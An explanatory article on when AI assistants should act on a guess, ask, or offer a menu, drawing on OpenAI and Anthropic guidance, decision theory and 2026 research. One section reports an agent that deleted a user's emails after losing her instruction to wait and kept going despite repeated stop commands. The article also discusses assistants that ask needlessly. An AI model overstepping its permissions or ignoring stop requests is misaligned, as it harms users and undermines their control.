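# When an AI assistant should offer options instead of acting on its best guess

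## What an assistant can do with an unclear request

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks people describe in ordinary language. Many assistants can now send messages, edit files, buy tickets and pay bills. People often leave details out of their requests. The assistant can then act on its best guess, meaning the action with the highest expected value for the user given its estimate of what the user wants. It can also ask a question, or offer several options and let the user pick. Decision theory and research on how people choose both help answer when it should do each.

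A request is underspecified if it fits several actions that the user would value differently, even given everything the assistant knows. That includes the conversation so far, stored memories and anything in the user's files or calendar, so whether a request is underspecified depends on which assistant receives it. "Who's on the Giants roster?" is underspecified for an assistant with no record of the user, but not for one whose memory shows that the user is a fan of the San Francisco baseball team. The condition about value excludes differences that don't matter to the user. If a hotel has two identical rooms on the same corridor, "book me a room" fits two actions, but hardly any guest would want to be asked which one.

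### Missing facts and missing preferences

Sometimes a request is unclear because it leaves out a fact the user already knows. In an example from *Scope services when in doubt*, one of Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products, a user tells a phone assistant to call Bill, and the assistant cannot tell whether the user means Bill G. or Bill C. The user can settle this with one word, and nothing about the two Bills will change which one they want to call.

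A missing preference is harder to ask about. Suppose the assistant does not know whether a traveller would rather stay near the venue or pay less. The traveller may not know either, because the answer depends on how much less and how far away. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel may change their mind on learning that it is an hour's bus ride from the venue. So a question asked without examples can get an answer the user would not stand by, and seeing actual hotels may help the user work out what they want.

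An assistant can often find a missing fact on its own, in a calendar or an old email. Past behaviour is weaker evidence about preferences. A person who took the cheapest room last year may have been paying for it themselves, while this year their employer is paying. Many requests leave out both facts and preferences. To write a good Valentine's card for someone's husband, an assistant needs to know what the couple have done together and whether the card should be funny or romantic.

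### The possible responses

Take a user who says "book me a hotel for the conference". The assistant finds the conference in the user's calendar, so it has the city, the venue and the dates. Three hotels have rooms. One is close to the venue, one is quiet and one is cheap, and each has only that one advantage. Nothing the assistant knows shows whether closeness, quiet or price matters most to this user. It could do any of the following:

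- Act silently: it books the hotel by the venue and reports that the booking is done.
- Act with disclosure: it books the same hotel and adds, "I picked the closest one. Tell me if you'd rather have somewhere quieter or cheaper and I'll change it."
- Ask an open question: "What matters most to you in a hotel?"
- Offer a menu, that is, a set of options to choose from: "Would you like the one by the venue, the quiet one or the cheap one?"
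- Offer a menu with a marked option: it shows the same three hotels with "recommended" beside the one by the venue, and books nothing until the user confirms.
- Decline to act: "I don't know enough to choose a hotel, so I haven't booked one."

These responses overlap a little. A clarifying question is any question the assistant asks to find out what the user meant, and it may list possible answers, as "Bill G. or Bill C.?" does. The assistant can also combine responses, for instance by placing a free hold on the room by the venue while it asks. Marking an option doesn't make it the default, which is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. If the assistant only marks a hotel, a user who never replies ends up without one. The user also ends up without a hotel if the assistant declines the request, though declining looks cautious.

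Many products now let an assistant show a card of clickable answers in the conversation, often with a box for typing something else. Tapping a button takes less effort than writing a reply, especially on a phone, so the card reduces the time and attention that a question or menu takes from the user. It may not shorten the delay, though. If the user has put the phone away, a booking is held up just as long as it would be if the assistant had asked for a typed reply. The assistant also has to write the buttons, so it needs a fair idea of what the user might want before it can offer a useful card.

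### What developers ask for

The companies that build assistants have published guidance on this, and none of them recommends always asking or always guessing. Microsoft's guidance, the shortest, tells designers that a system uncertain about a user's goal should ask or offer a reduced service, since a question can be less trouble than a call to the wrong person. Microsoft also tells designers to build systems that can estimate their own uncertainty, which this approach requires. Its design patterns include "Disambiguate before acting" and asking new users about their preferences, which roughly match the split between missing facts and missing preferences.

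The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, about the first version in 2024, has a single line on unclear requests, "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", in a list of default behaviours. The October 2025 version has a full section, which tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to search the context and trusted outside sources before asking the user (OpenAI, 2025). Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, or the task is too unclear or difficult, the assistant should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. If a question would be trivial, OpenAI suggests stating the answer as an assumption that the user can correct. The section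 is a guideline, the weakest rank of instruction in the document, so even hints in the context can override it.

OpenAI's worked examples give a better idea of where the line falls:

| Request | Approved response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams, or use a memory that the user follows one of them | Pick a team without any context |
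| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about tone and shared memories | Write a generic card |
| Translate Python code to JavaScript, output code only | Assume a runtime environment and note it in a code comment | Ask which runtime |
| What is this pill for? (blurry photo) | Ask for the name on the label | Guess ibuprofen, or just say "I can't answer that" |

The pill and JavaScript cases are easy to explain. A wrong guess about medicine can hurt someone, and a developer who wants only code is probably passing it to a program, which cannot answer questions. The Rochester and Giants cases are harder to reconcile. Both involve an ambiguous name, and in both the user could correct a wrong guess with about one extra message. OpenAI's only comment on the rejected Giants answer is that the assistant guessed without context, which is also true of the approved Rochester answer. The difference is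 probably that a guess about which Rochester the user means is much more likely to be right than a guess about which Giants. The Rochester answer also ends with an offer to switch, unlike the Giants answer. If the odds do explain the difference, the hotel request looks more like the Giants case, since the assistant has three candidates and none is more likely than the others.

An assistant should take more care when a request involves spending money or taking steps that can't be undone. In OpenAI's travel example, a user wants a business trip to London booked through a saved account, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. In the response OpenAI approves, the assistant first reads back its plan, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. It states its assumptions before acting, whereas the Rochester assistant states its assumption along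 with the answer. OpenAI also says the assistant may announce an action that the request logically requires and carry it out without waiting for approval, but needs the user's agreement for actions that go beyond what the request clearly implies. A request to "book me a hotel" plainly permits the assistant to book one of the three, but doesn't help it decide which.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose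 and act for themselves.

The addition to OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to unclear requests is a subsection on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report from a German site for IT professionals, summarises the rule as saying that where something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, for example by treating someone as a budget traveller after one night in a cheap hotel.

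In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. On his reading, a model facing an ambiguous question should now cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer safer alternatives. He quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model puts its own judgment in place of the user's. He also notes that users can now explicitly set aside the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. He regrets this change, but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

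His main criticism is that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases, because several considerations already determine the answer. The changed bank details are arguably one such example. Almost anyone would want the agent to check, because the sum may be large, fraud is a real possibility and asking takes seconds. Whether to ask is less obvious when the choice is between three decent hotels.

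Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgment and less on worked cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that guides Claude's training, says Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so offering only one may be too literal. A list of options is the best answer here, and the assistant doesn't need to ask anything. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal.

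Askell and colleagues say Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, without making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They don't define genuine ambiguity, and deciding what counts as genuine is most of the difficulty. They also point out that people have background standards they might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. A programmer who wants a bug fixed expects the fix in the same programming language and would not think to say so. Likewise, a traveller asked what matters in a hotel may answer "price" and still expect a private bathroom.

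The constitution also addresses user autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. This covers users who have already decided, but it gives less guidance on users who haven't, and who may or may not want to. Some people want to choose their own hotel, for example, while others ask an assistant so that they don't have to think about it.

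All of this guidance describes how models are meant to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

### Two complaints

People complain that assistants guess wrongly. OpenAI's Model Spec mentions an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop", and one that sends a text meant for the user's spouse to an ex. A wrong guess when booking a hotel is milder, but the user could still arrive to find a non-refundable room above a nightclub, which a single question would have prevented.

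People also complain that assistants ask too much. A user who wants a hotel booked and gets questions about budget, distance, noise and breakfast saves little effort over using a booking site. Anthropic treats this as a failure, and Askell and colleagues write that the risks of an overly cautious Claude are "just as real" to the company as those of a harmful one.

Unless an assistant gets better at telling which requests need a question, asking more often will reduce its wrong guesses but annoy more people. Extra questions may not even add much safety. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically, and those users would also approve the assistant's mistakes.

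## Deciding whether to act, ask or offer options

An assistant can use decision theory to decide which requests need a question. For each possible response, it estimates how good the result would be for the user in each possible situation, weights those estimates by how likely the situations are, and adds them up. It then picks the response with the highest total. Researchers applied this method to office software more than twenty years before language models could book hotels.

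### When a program should act unasked

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

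Horvitz starts from four outcomes. The user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), and the program either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A). Each outcome has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. Horvitz leaves the numbers open, so these are only an illustration:

| | User wants an appointment (G) | User doesn't (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts (A) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Program does nothing (¬A) | 0.4 | 1 |

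Doing nothing for a user who wants an appointment still scores 0.4, because they can make the appointment by hand. Acting for a user who doesn't want one scores 0.2, because a window opens over the email they were reading. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: 1 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p
- Doing nothing: 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

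These are equal when p = 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. Horvitz calls this threshold p*. The program should act when p is above p* and leave the user alone when p is below it.

The threshold, p*, depends on the harm of an unwanted action, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is 0.8 here, and the loss when the program doesn't take a wanted one, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is 0.6. It equals the harm divided by the sum of the two. If the harm were ten times as large, p* would be 8/8.6, or 0.93. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, plots a similar curve, in which the threshold approaches 1 as mistakes become more harmful.

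Horvitz also points out that the utilities change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted window is worse for someone deep in another task. If its utility falls from 0.2 to 0, p* rises to 0.63. A user in a hurry loses more when the program does nothing. If the utility of doing nothing falls from 0.4 to 0.1, p* drops to 0.47.

Asking adds a third line to the graph. Suppose a question has a utility of 0.85 if the user wants an appointment, slightly less than having it made at once, and 0.8 if they don't. Its expected utility is then 0.8 + 0.05p. This is higher than doing nothing when p is above 0.31 and higher than acting when p is below 0.80, so the program should ask between those values. Asking helps most near the old threshold. At p = 0.57, its expected utility is 0.83, compared with 0.66 for either acting or doing nothing. If the utility of asking were 0.2 lower in both cases, the program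 should never ask.

Sometimes a program can avoid both asking and guessing by doing only part of the task. When LookOut could not find a specific day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

### What an answer is worth

LookOut had one goal to guess about, whereas the assistant booking a conference hotel has three candidates. Suppose it believes that the user cares most about closeness with probability 0.5, quiet with probability 0.3 and price with probability 0.2, and that the hotels are worth the following to each kind of user:

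| Hotel | Cares about closeness (0.5) | Cares about quiet (0.3) | Cares about price (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 100 | 30 | 40 | 67 |
| Quiet | 40 | 100 | 30 | 56 |
| Cheap | 50 | 40 | 100 | 57 |

The best guess is Near, worth 67. If the assistant offers all three options and the user picks the right one, the result is worth 100. Suppose the interruption reduces that by 8, and reading and considering each option reduces it by 5. Offering the options is then worth 100 − 8 − 15 = 77, which is more than 67, so the assistant should offer them.

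The gap between 100 and 67 is the expected value of information: how much better the assistant expects its choice to be after an answer than before it, leaving out the cost of asking. The idea is much older than AI assistants, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version for language models. Let b(θ) be the probability the assistant gives to each possible state θ of the user's wishes, and U(θ,a) the utility of action a in that state. The value of acting now is the value of the best action under current beliefs:

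V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ,a)

An answer y to question q would change the beliefs to b_y. The value of the question is the average value of acting after each possible answer, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant asks the question whose value of information (VoI) most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts if no question's VoI exceeds its burden. The hotel menu has a VoI of 33 and a burden of 23, which leaves a net value of 10.

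That margin of 10 is small enough for modest changes to reverse the decision:

- **Probability.** If a memory raises the chance that the user cares most about closeness above 0.65, with quiet and price still in the ratio 3 to 2, booking Near is better.
- **Stakes.** If all the hotel values shrink to less than about 70% of their size, the differences no longer justify the menu. If they grow tenfold, the menu wins by 977 to 670.
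- **Interruption cost.** If interrupting costs more than 18, for instance because the user is giving a talk, the assistant should book Near.

How disruptive an interruption is depends partly on its timing. Horvitz's team found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer in those cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey in which task outcomes depended on when an interruption came.

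The same method can be used to compare an open question with the menu. If the assistant asks "What matters most to you in a hotel?", the user has no options to read but has to compose an answer. Suppose this lowers the value by 10, on top of the 8 for interrupting. If the answer always led to the right hotel, the question would be worth 82, compared with 77 for the menu. But if the assistant books Near whenever the answer is too vague to use, the menu is better once more than about 15% of answers are too vague. Vague answers are probably more common with preferences than with facts. However, the menu's 77 is also a high estimate, because it assumes that the assistant has found the right options to show and that the user always recognises the best one.

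A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If one hotel is close, quiet and cheap, the assistant should book it without asking which of these the user cares about. The answer would reduce its uncertainty about the user, but it would have no value because the booking would be the same. The value of information therefore differs from expected information gain, which *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, about the user's goal. An assistant that maximised information gain alone could ask many informative questions that don't affect what it does.

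*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the same point into a test that needs no probabilities. The assistant should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. It should ask if the request is feasible under each preference but no single action suits them all. If nothing can satisfy the request, for example because no flat is within both the budget and the commuting limit, learning more about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose relaxing a constraint. In the hotel example, no single hotel suits every preference, assuming that a user who wants quiet would reject Near, so the assistant shouldn't act. But the test ignores the burden of asking, so the assistant would have to ask even if the user were 99% likely to want Near.

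Dong and colleagues tested the full calculation on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point if correct, or a patient's disease, worth 10. They compared the calculation with simpler methods, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. A confidence threshold doesn't account for how many points the answer is worth. Across all tasks, the calculation matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65.

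The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a tuned confidence threshold. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should not do worse on average than acting at once, because it can always choose to act at once. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

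### Bookings the user can change

Now suppose the user can change a wrong booking but loses 10 points for the trouble, and notices the mistake in time with probability q. A user who wants quiet and notices the mistake ends up with 90 instead of 30, and one who wants a low price ends up with 90 instead of 40. The expected gain is q × (0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 50) = 28q, so booking Near is worth 67 + 28q. This exceeds the menu's 77 when q is above about 0.36. An assistant that is fairly sure the user would notice a bad booking should therefore book first, even though it has only an even chance of being right.

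This formula leaves out the effort of checking. If we deduct 3 points from every user for reading the confirmation, q has to exceed 0.46. Once the deduction for changing the booking passes 46 points, the menu is better even if the user is certain to notice.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far an agent can undo them. Searching for rooms changes nothing, and an agent can fully release a free hold. It must pay a fee to cancel some bookings, and it cannot recover the money for a non-refundable room. The paper's main argument is that better planning cannot remove these costs once the agent has acted, though developers can change the tools so that actions are easier to undo or irreversible steps come later. Placing a free hold and offering the menu could therefore be better than booking Near or only asking.

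Being able to reverse an action helps little if the user discovers a problem too late. If an assistant chooses between two hotels and books the one above a nightclub, a user who wanted quiet may not find out until midnight, when the other hotel is full. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, warn that agents can transfer money, send emails or modify files without the user immediately realising. The main reason for an assistant to state its assumptions when it acts is that the user is then more likely to notice a wrong one in time.

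In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a controller that chooses at each step whether an agent should ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. It scores each choice as the probability of success, minus a weighted penalty for interaction, minus a weighted probability of a critical error. They define a critical error as an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

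To train the controller, the researchers needed to know what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted kind of action from each one, and then let the agent carry on as usual, which produced 3,115 outcomes. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the controller raised the benchmark score modestly, by up to 0.0575. Critical errors followed in roughly 3% to 5% of cases, whichever kind of action came first. The comparison is rough because different actions were available at different points, but it suggests that asking one question offers little protection if the agent then carries on as before.

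### Estimating the probabilities

The assistant needs a way to estimate its probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares several ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty. One is to run the model several times on the same request and see how often the results agree. If ten runs produced five bookings at Near, three at Quiet and two at Cheap, the estimates would match the probabilities in the hotel table.

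But variation between runs may not match variation between users. A model that learned in training to favour central hotels might pick Near ten times out of ten, even with no information about the user. Ten runs at every step also take ten times as much computation. Some other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, but most commercial services don't reveal these. Others train a separate predictor on labelled examples, which developers may not have.

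Developers can also have the model rate its own confidence. Matsnev objects that a single confidence score mixes two problems. An assistant shopping for a shirt should search more carefully if it is unsure because hundreds of shirts look alike, but it should ask if it is unsure because the user never gave a size. He therefore has the model report both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request, which ranges from 0 if the request is complete to 1 if critical details are missing. The agent asks the user when uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5.

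Matsnev tested this on five models with shopping and household tasks, removing details from half of the requests. He scored the agents with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an agent asks about missing details and avoids needless questions. On average, the two-number method scored 0.21 to 0.28 higher than methods with a single confidence score. It scored 0.68 on household tasks but only 0.46 on shopping. GPT-5.1 asked about roughly a tenth of the shopping requests with missing details, and about three quarters of its questions were about requests that were already complete. More capable models are now available, so current assistants may do better.

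The models were also overconfident. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the method and task. An error of that size could easily lead the assistant to the wrong choice in the hotel example. If it believes the user is 80% likely to care most about closeness, it expects booking Near to be worth 87 and skips the menu. If the true figure is 50%, booking Near is worth only 67, while offering the menu would have been worth 77.

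Asking a model about its uncertainty may also distract it from the task. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with Matsnev's method. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency in newer models. They gave each model 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs, half of which it could solve without asking anything or changing a constraint. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it should have acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. The results may differ from Matsnev's because missing information is easier to notice in these problems. They present a missing preference or an unsettled objective as part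 of the problem, which encourages the model to ask, whereas nothing in a shopping request without a size draws attention to the omission.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Li and colleagues also used pairs of similar problems, only one of which called for a question or a change to the constraints. When they spelled out what the answer had to contain, GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 98% of pairs, up from 77%. Its apparent tendency to ask too much was therefore partly a response to how they had posed the problems.

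Small doubts also add up. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* gives the example of a voice assistant that judges whether someone was addressing it, who was speaking and what they said. If it is 95% sure of each, it is only about 86% sure of all three. That is enough for actions where a mistake would do little harm, but not for those where it would do serious harm. The paper also notes that developers can usually describe the harm only in words, such as "hard to undo". The exact figures in the hotel example therefore matter less than which way each factor pushes the decision.

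A model can also give a sensible probability and then make a choice that doesn't fit it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes prompts that can reveal this. They specify the relative rewards for correct decisions and require both a probability and a choice between acting and holding back, so a researcher can check whether the two agree.

### The deleted emails

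In February 2026 an AI agent deleted a user's emails when she had asked it only for suggestions. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. It had worked in a test inbox for weeks before she tried it on her real one, according to the Fortune report *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). The software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced her instruction, which was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to".

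Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text compresses what it has so far. Her instruction was lost in the process. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files.

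In the screenshot Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was using. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one of its commands was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, so some messages may have survived.

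Yue had already told the agent to offer suggestions and wait, but the agent lost that instruction. Better estimates of what she wanted would therefore not have been a reliable safeguard. A safer design would enforce such a limit outside the conversation, for example by withholding the delete command until the user approves a list, so that the limit holds even if the agent loses the instruction.

The case also shows a weakness in the formula 67 + 28q. Yue noticed the mistake within minutes but could not stop it from her phone. For an agent that works quickly, q should be the probability that the user notices a mistake and can still do something about it.

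### Decisions that belong to the user

Yue had explicitly kept the decision for herself. Arguably, some decisions belong to the user even when the user hasn't said so and the assistant's guess is very good. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that its user will accept a job offer. Horvitz's rule could favour sending the acceptance, since the user would very likely welcome it. Most people would still object, including many who were about to accept. They expect to make that commitment themselves, and they might have changed their minds while writing the letter.

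Representing this objection mathematically requires more than Horvitz's four utilities. In his model only unwanted actions do harm, so the expected harm approaches zero as the assistant becomes certain that the user wants the action. Liu and colleagues penalise any irreversible action that lacks the required authorisation, even if the user would have wanted it, and that penalty does not shrink as the assistant's guess improves. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also treats authorisation separately from belief. In its account, asking a question can be worthwhile even when the assistant already knows the answer, because the answer gives permission.

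With a penalty, the assistant can still act if the benefit is large enough, which a strict ban would not allow. This is useful in an emergency, such as when a thief is emptying the user's account and the assistant can't reach the user. For ordinary irreversible actions a ban looks safer, because an overconfident model would too often conclude that the benefit outweighs the penalty.

Asking for permission can also protect the developer more than the user. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) reports researcher Kate Crawford's complaint that companies avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. A company could also blame a user who pressed "confirm" without understanding what they were approving.

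The main reply to the argument from authority is that being asked about trivial details also burdens a person's autonomy. Someone who delegates a hotel booking has chosen to spend their attention elsewhere, and asking them about pillows returns a decision they had delegated. Dong and colleagues' method is designed to ask only worthwhile questions, but they still want users to be able to decline a question or tell the assistant to go ahead without asking.

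Users can also set a rule for when the assistant should act or ask, instead of deciding each case themselves. LookOut let people set their own utilities for the outcomes, or just the two probability thresholds for asking and for acting. Few people would want to choose probabilities for every kind of task, but many could say "ask me before spending more than £200". They can't foresee every case, so the assistant would still need to use judgment where their rule doesn't apply.

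The assistant should also consider how much the request already permits. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent makes a payment. Handling it could also have meant rejecting it or just telling the user about it, so the agent had no permission to pay and should have asked, even if paying was the most likely meaning. The hotel request does permit a booking, and an ordinary work trip gives little reason to assume that the user wants to pick the hotel personally, so the assistant can go by the expected values. If the user adds "anything decent is fine", it should book Near without offering options.

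## Acting first and showing which choices were made

When an assistant books Near without offering a menu, telling the user only "Your hotel is booked" doesn't even reveal that there was a choice. If the assistant also says which choices it made, the user learns much of what a menu would have told them, but with a room already reserved, and doesn't need to reply if they're happy with the guess.

Acting first and disclosing the choices also avoids the delay of asking a question, and lets the user decide when to read about them. *LHAW* (2026), a paper about tasks that take an agent dozens or hundreds of steps, adds that asking too often reduces the user's trust. But when the assistant acts first, the user has to notice any wrong guesses.

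### From hidden choice to disclosed choice

*Agentic Path Maps*, a University of Washington study (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher learns that the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the pupils were state residents. The price was correct for the request as written, so a more accurate agent could have made the same mistake.

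To disclose such a choice, the agent first has to find it by comparing the request with the work and listing the decisions it made that the request left open. Two experimental systems do this automatically. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side panel that reads an agent's reasoning and output as they appear and picks out decisions the user never specified. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a coding agent rereads its finished plan for unstated assumptions. Neither method is certain to work, since an agent that never considered whether ticket prices depend on residency could easily miss it on a second reading too.

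Most of the choices an assistant detects aren't worth mentioning. In the hotel example, acting first gains 28 points on average if users always notice a wrong booking in time, and nothing if they never do. If a line about the quiet and cheap hotels raises the chance of noticing from 20% to 70%, it gains half of 28, or 14 points, which is far more than the one or two points lost by making the user read it. Now suppose one user in ten would want a different breakfast arrangement, and would gain 10 points from the change. With the same rise in noticing, a line about breakfast gains only half a point. That is less than the loss from reading it, so the assistant should leave it out.

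Waypoint uses rougher rules. It tells the agent to highlight decisions that depart from the request, the existing code or common practice, and those with high stakes, such as security. Other details go in expandable sections. Which decisions are worth showing also depends on the user. One designer who tried Sidecar saw cards about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font.

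The assistant should also state the alternative it didn't take. "I assumed everyone is a state resident" helps the teacher only if they realise that other visitors pay more. People seldom supply alternatives themselves. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 novice data analysts what they would try next after seeing an AI-generated analysis, only six named a different variable or model. Ten more wanted to change the variables or model but didn't say how. Waypoint therefore shows each major decision with the reason for it and the options the agent rejected. It also separates assumptions the agent confirmed in the code from those it only asserts. A booking assistant could similarly distinguish "you asked for somewhere quiet last time" from "I guessed".

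Finally, the choices have to be easy to change. In Waypoint, the user can reject an assumption directly, without explaining in a chat message which one they mean. Sidecar can draft the follow-up instruction. Participants moved 28 such drafts and notes into the main agent's message box and sent half of them without further editing. But these features don't help if the assistant has booked a non-refundable room, so it has to prepare for changes before it acts, for instance by choosing a rate with free cancellation.

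Some users would also delegate more if they could see and undo what an agent does. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers and analysed 175 answers about what would make them give coding agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, seeing what the agent does and why in 35%, and limiting or undoing mistakes in 19%.

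### Reversing an early choice

A choice is easy to correct only while little else depends on it. Suppose the assistant books Near, then reserves a table at the restaurant downstairs, orders a taxi from the airport and tells a colleague to meet the user in the lobby. If the user then asks for the quiet hotel, the assistant must also change three other arrangements, and the colleague may not read the second message. Some users will keep Near only because it is already booked.

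*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that in long tasks, clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through. By then, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed had fallen from 0.78 to the baseline. Clarifying the inputs, the material the agent was to work with, kept some value until about halfway. After the midpoint, agents that asked did worse than agents that never asked.

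Those figures are for answers to an agent's questions, but a correction after a disclosure gives the agent much the same information, so it probably loses value in a similar way. Even a complete and accurate disclosure may come too late if the assistant makes it at the end of a long task. An assistant should therefore disclose a guess about the goal as soon as it makes it, but can leave smaller choices for the final message.

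When the user reverses a choice, the assistant should pause any work that relies on it, find what it has already built or booked on that basis, and tell the user which parts it can't undo and how much time or money the change will take. It should then check that it has made the change everywhere, because agents sometimes make a change only partly. In the Waypoint study, a developer using an ordinary planning tool asked the agent to restructure some code to avoid editing 83 places individually. The agent put this in its plan and created the new module, but connected only one of the places to it and patched the rest separately, across 34 files.

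### What happens when people see the choices

Before designing Sidecar, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily about what they do during waits of between 15 seconds and several minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Users may therefore learn very little from an agent that displays everything it does.

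Sidecar replaces that record with short cards. A decision card names a choice the agent has made, such as the formula it used to calculate how many dishes a shared meal needs. An explore card suggests something the user hasn't considered, such as tracking guests' allergies. Users can ignore either kind, and Sidecar can't alter the agent's work itself.

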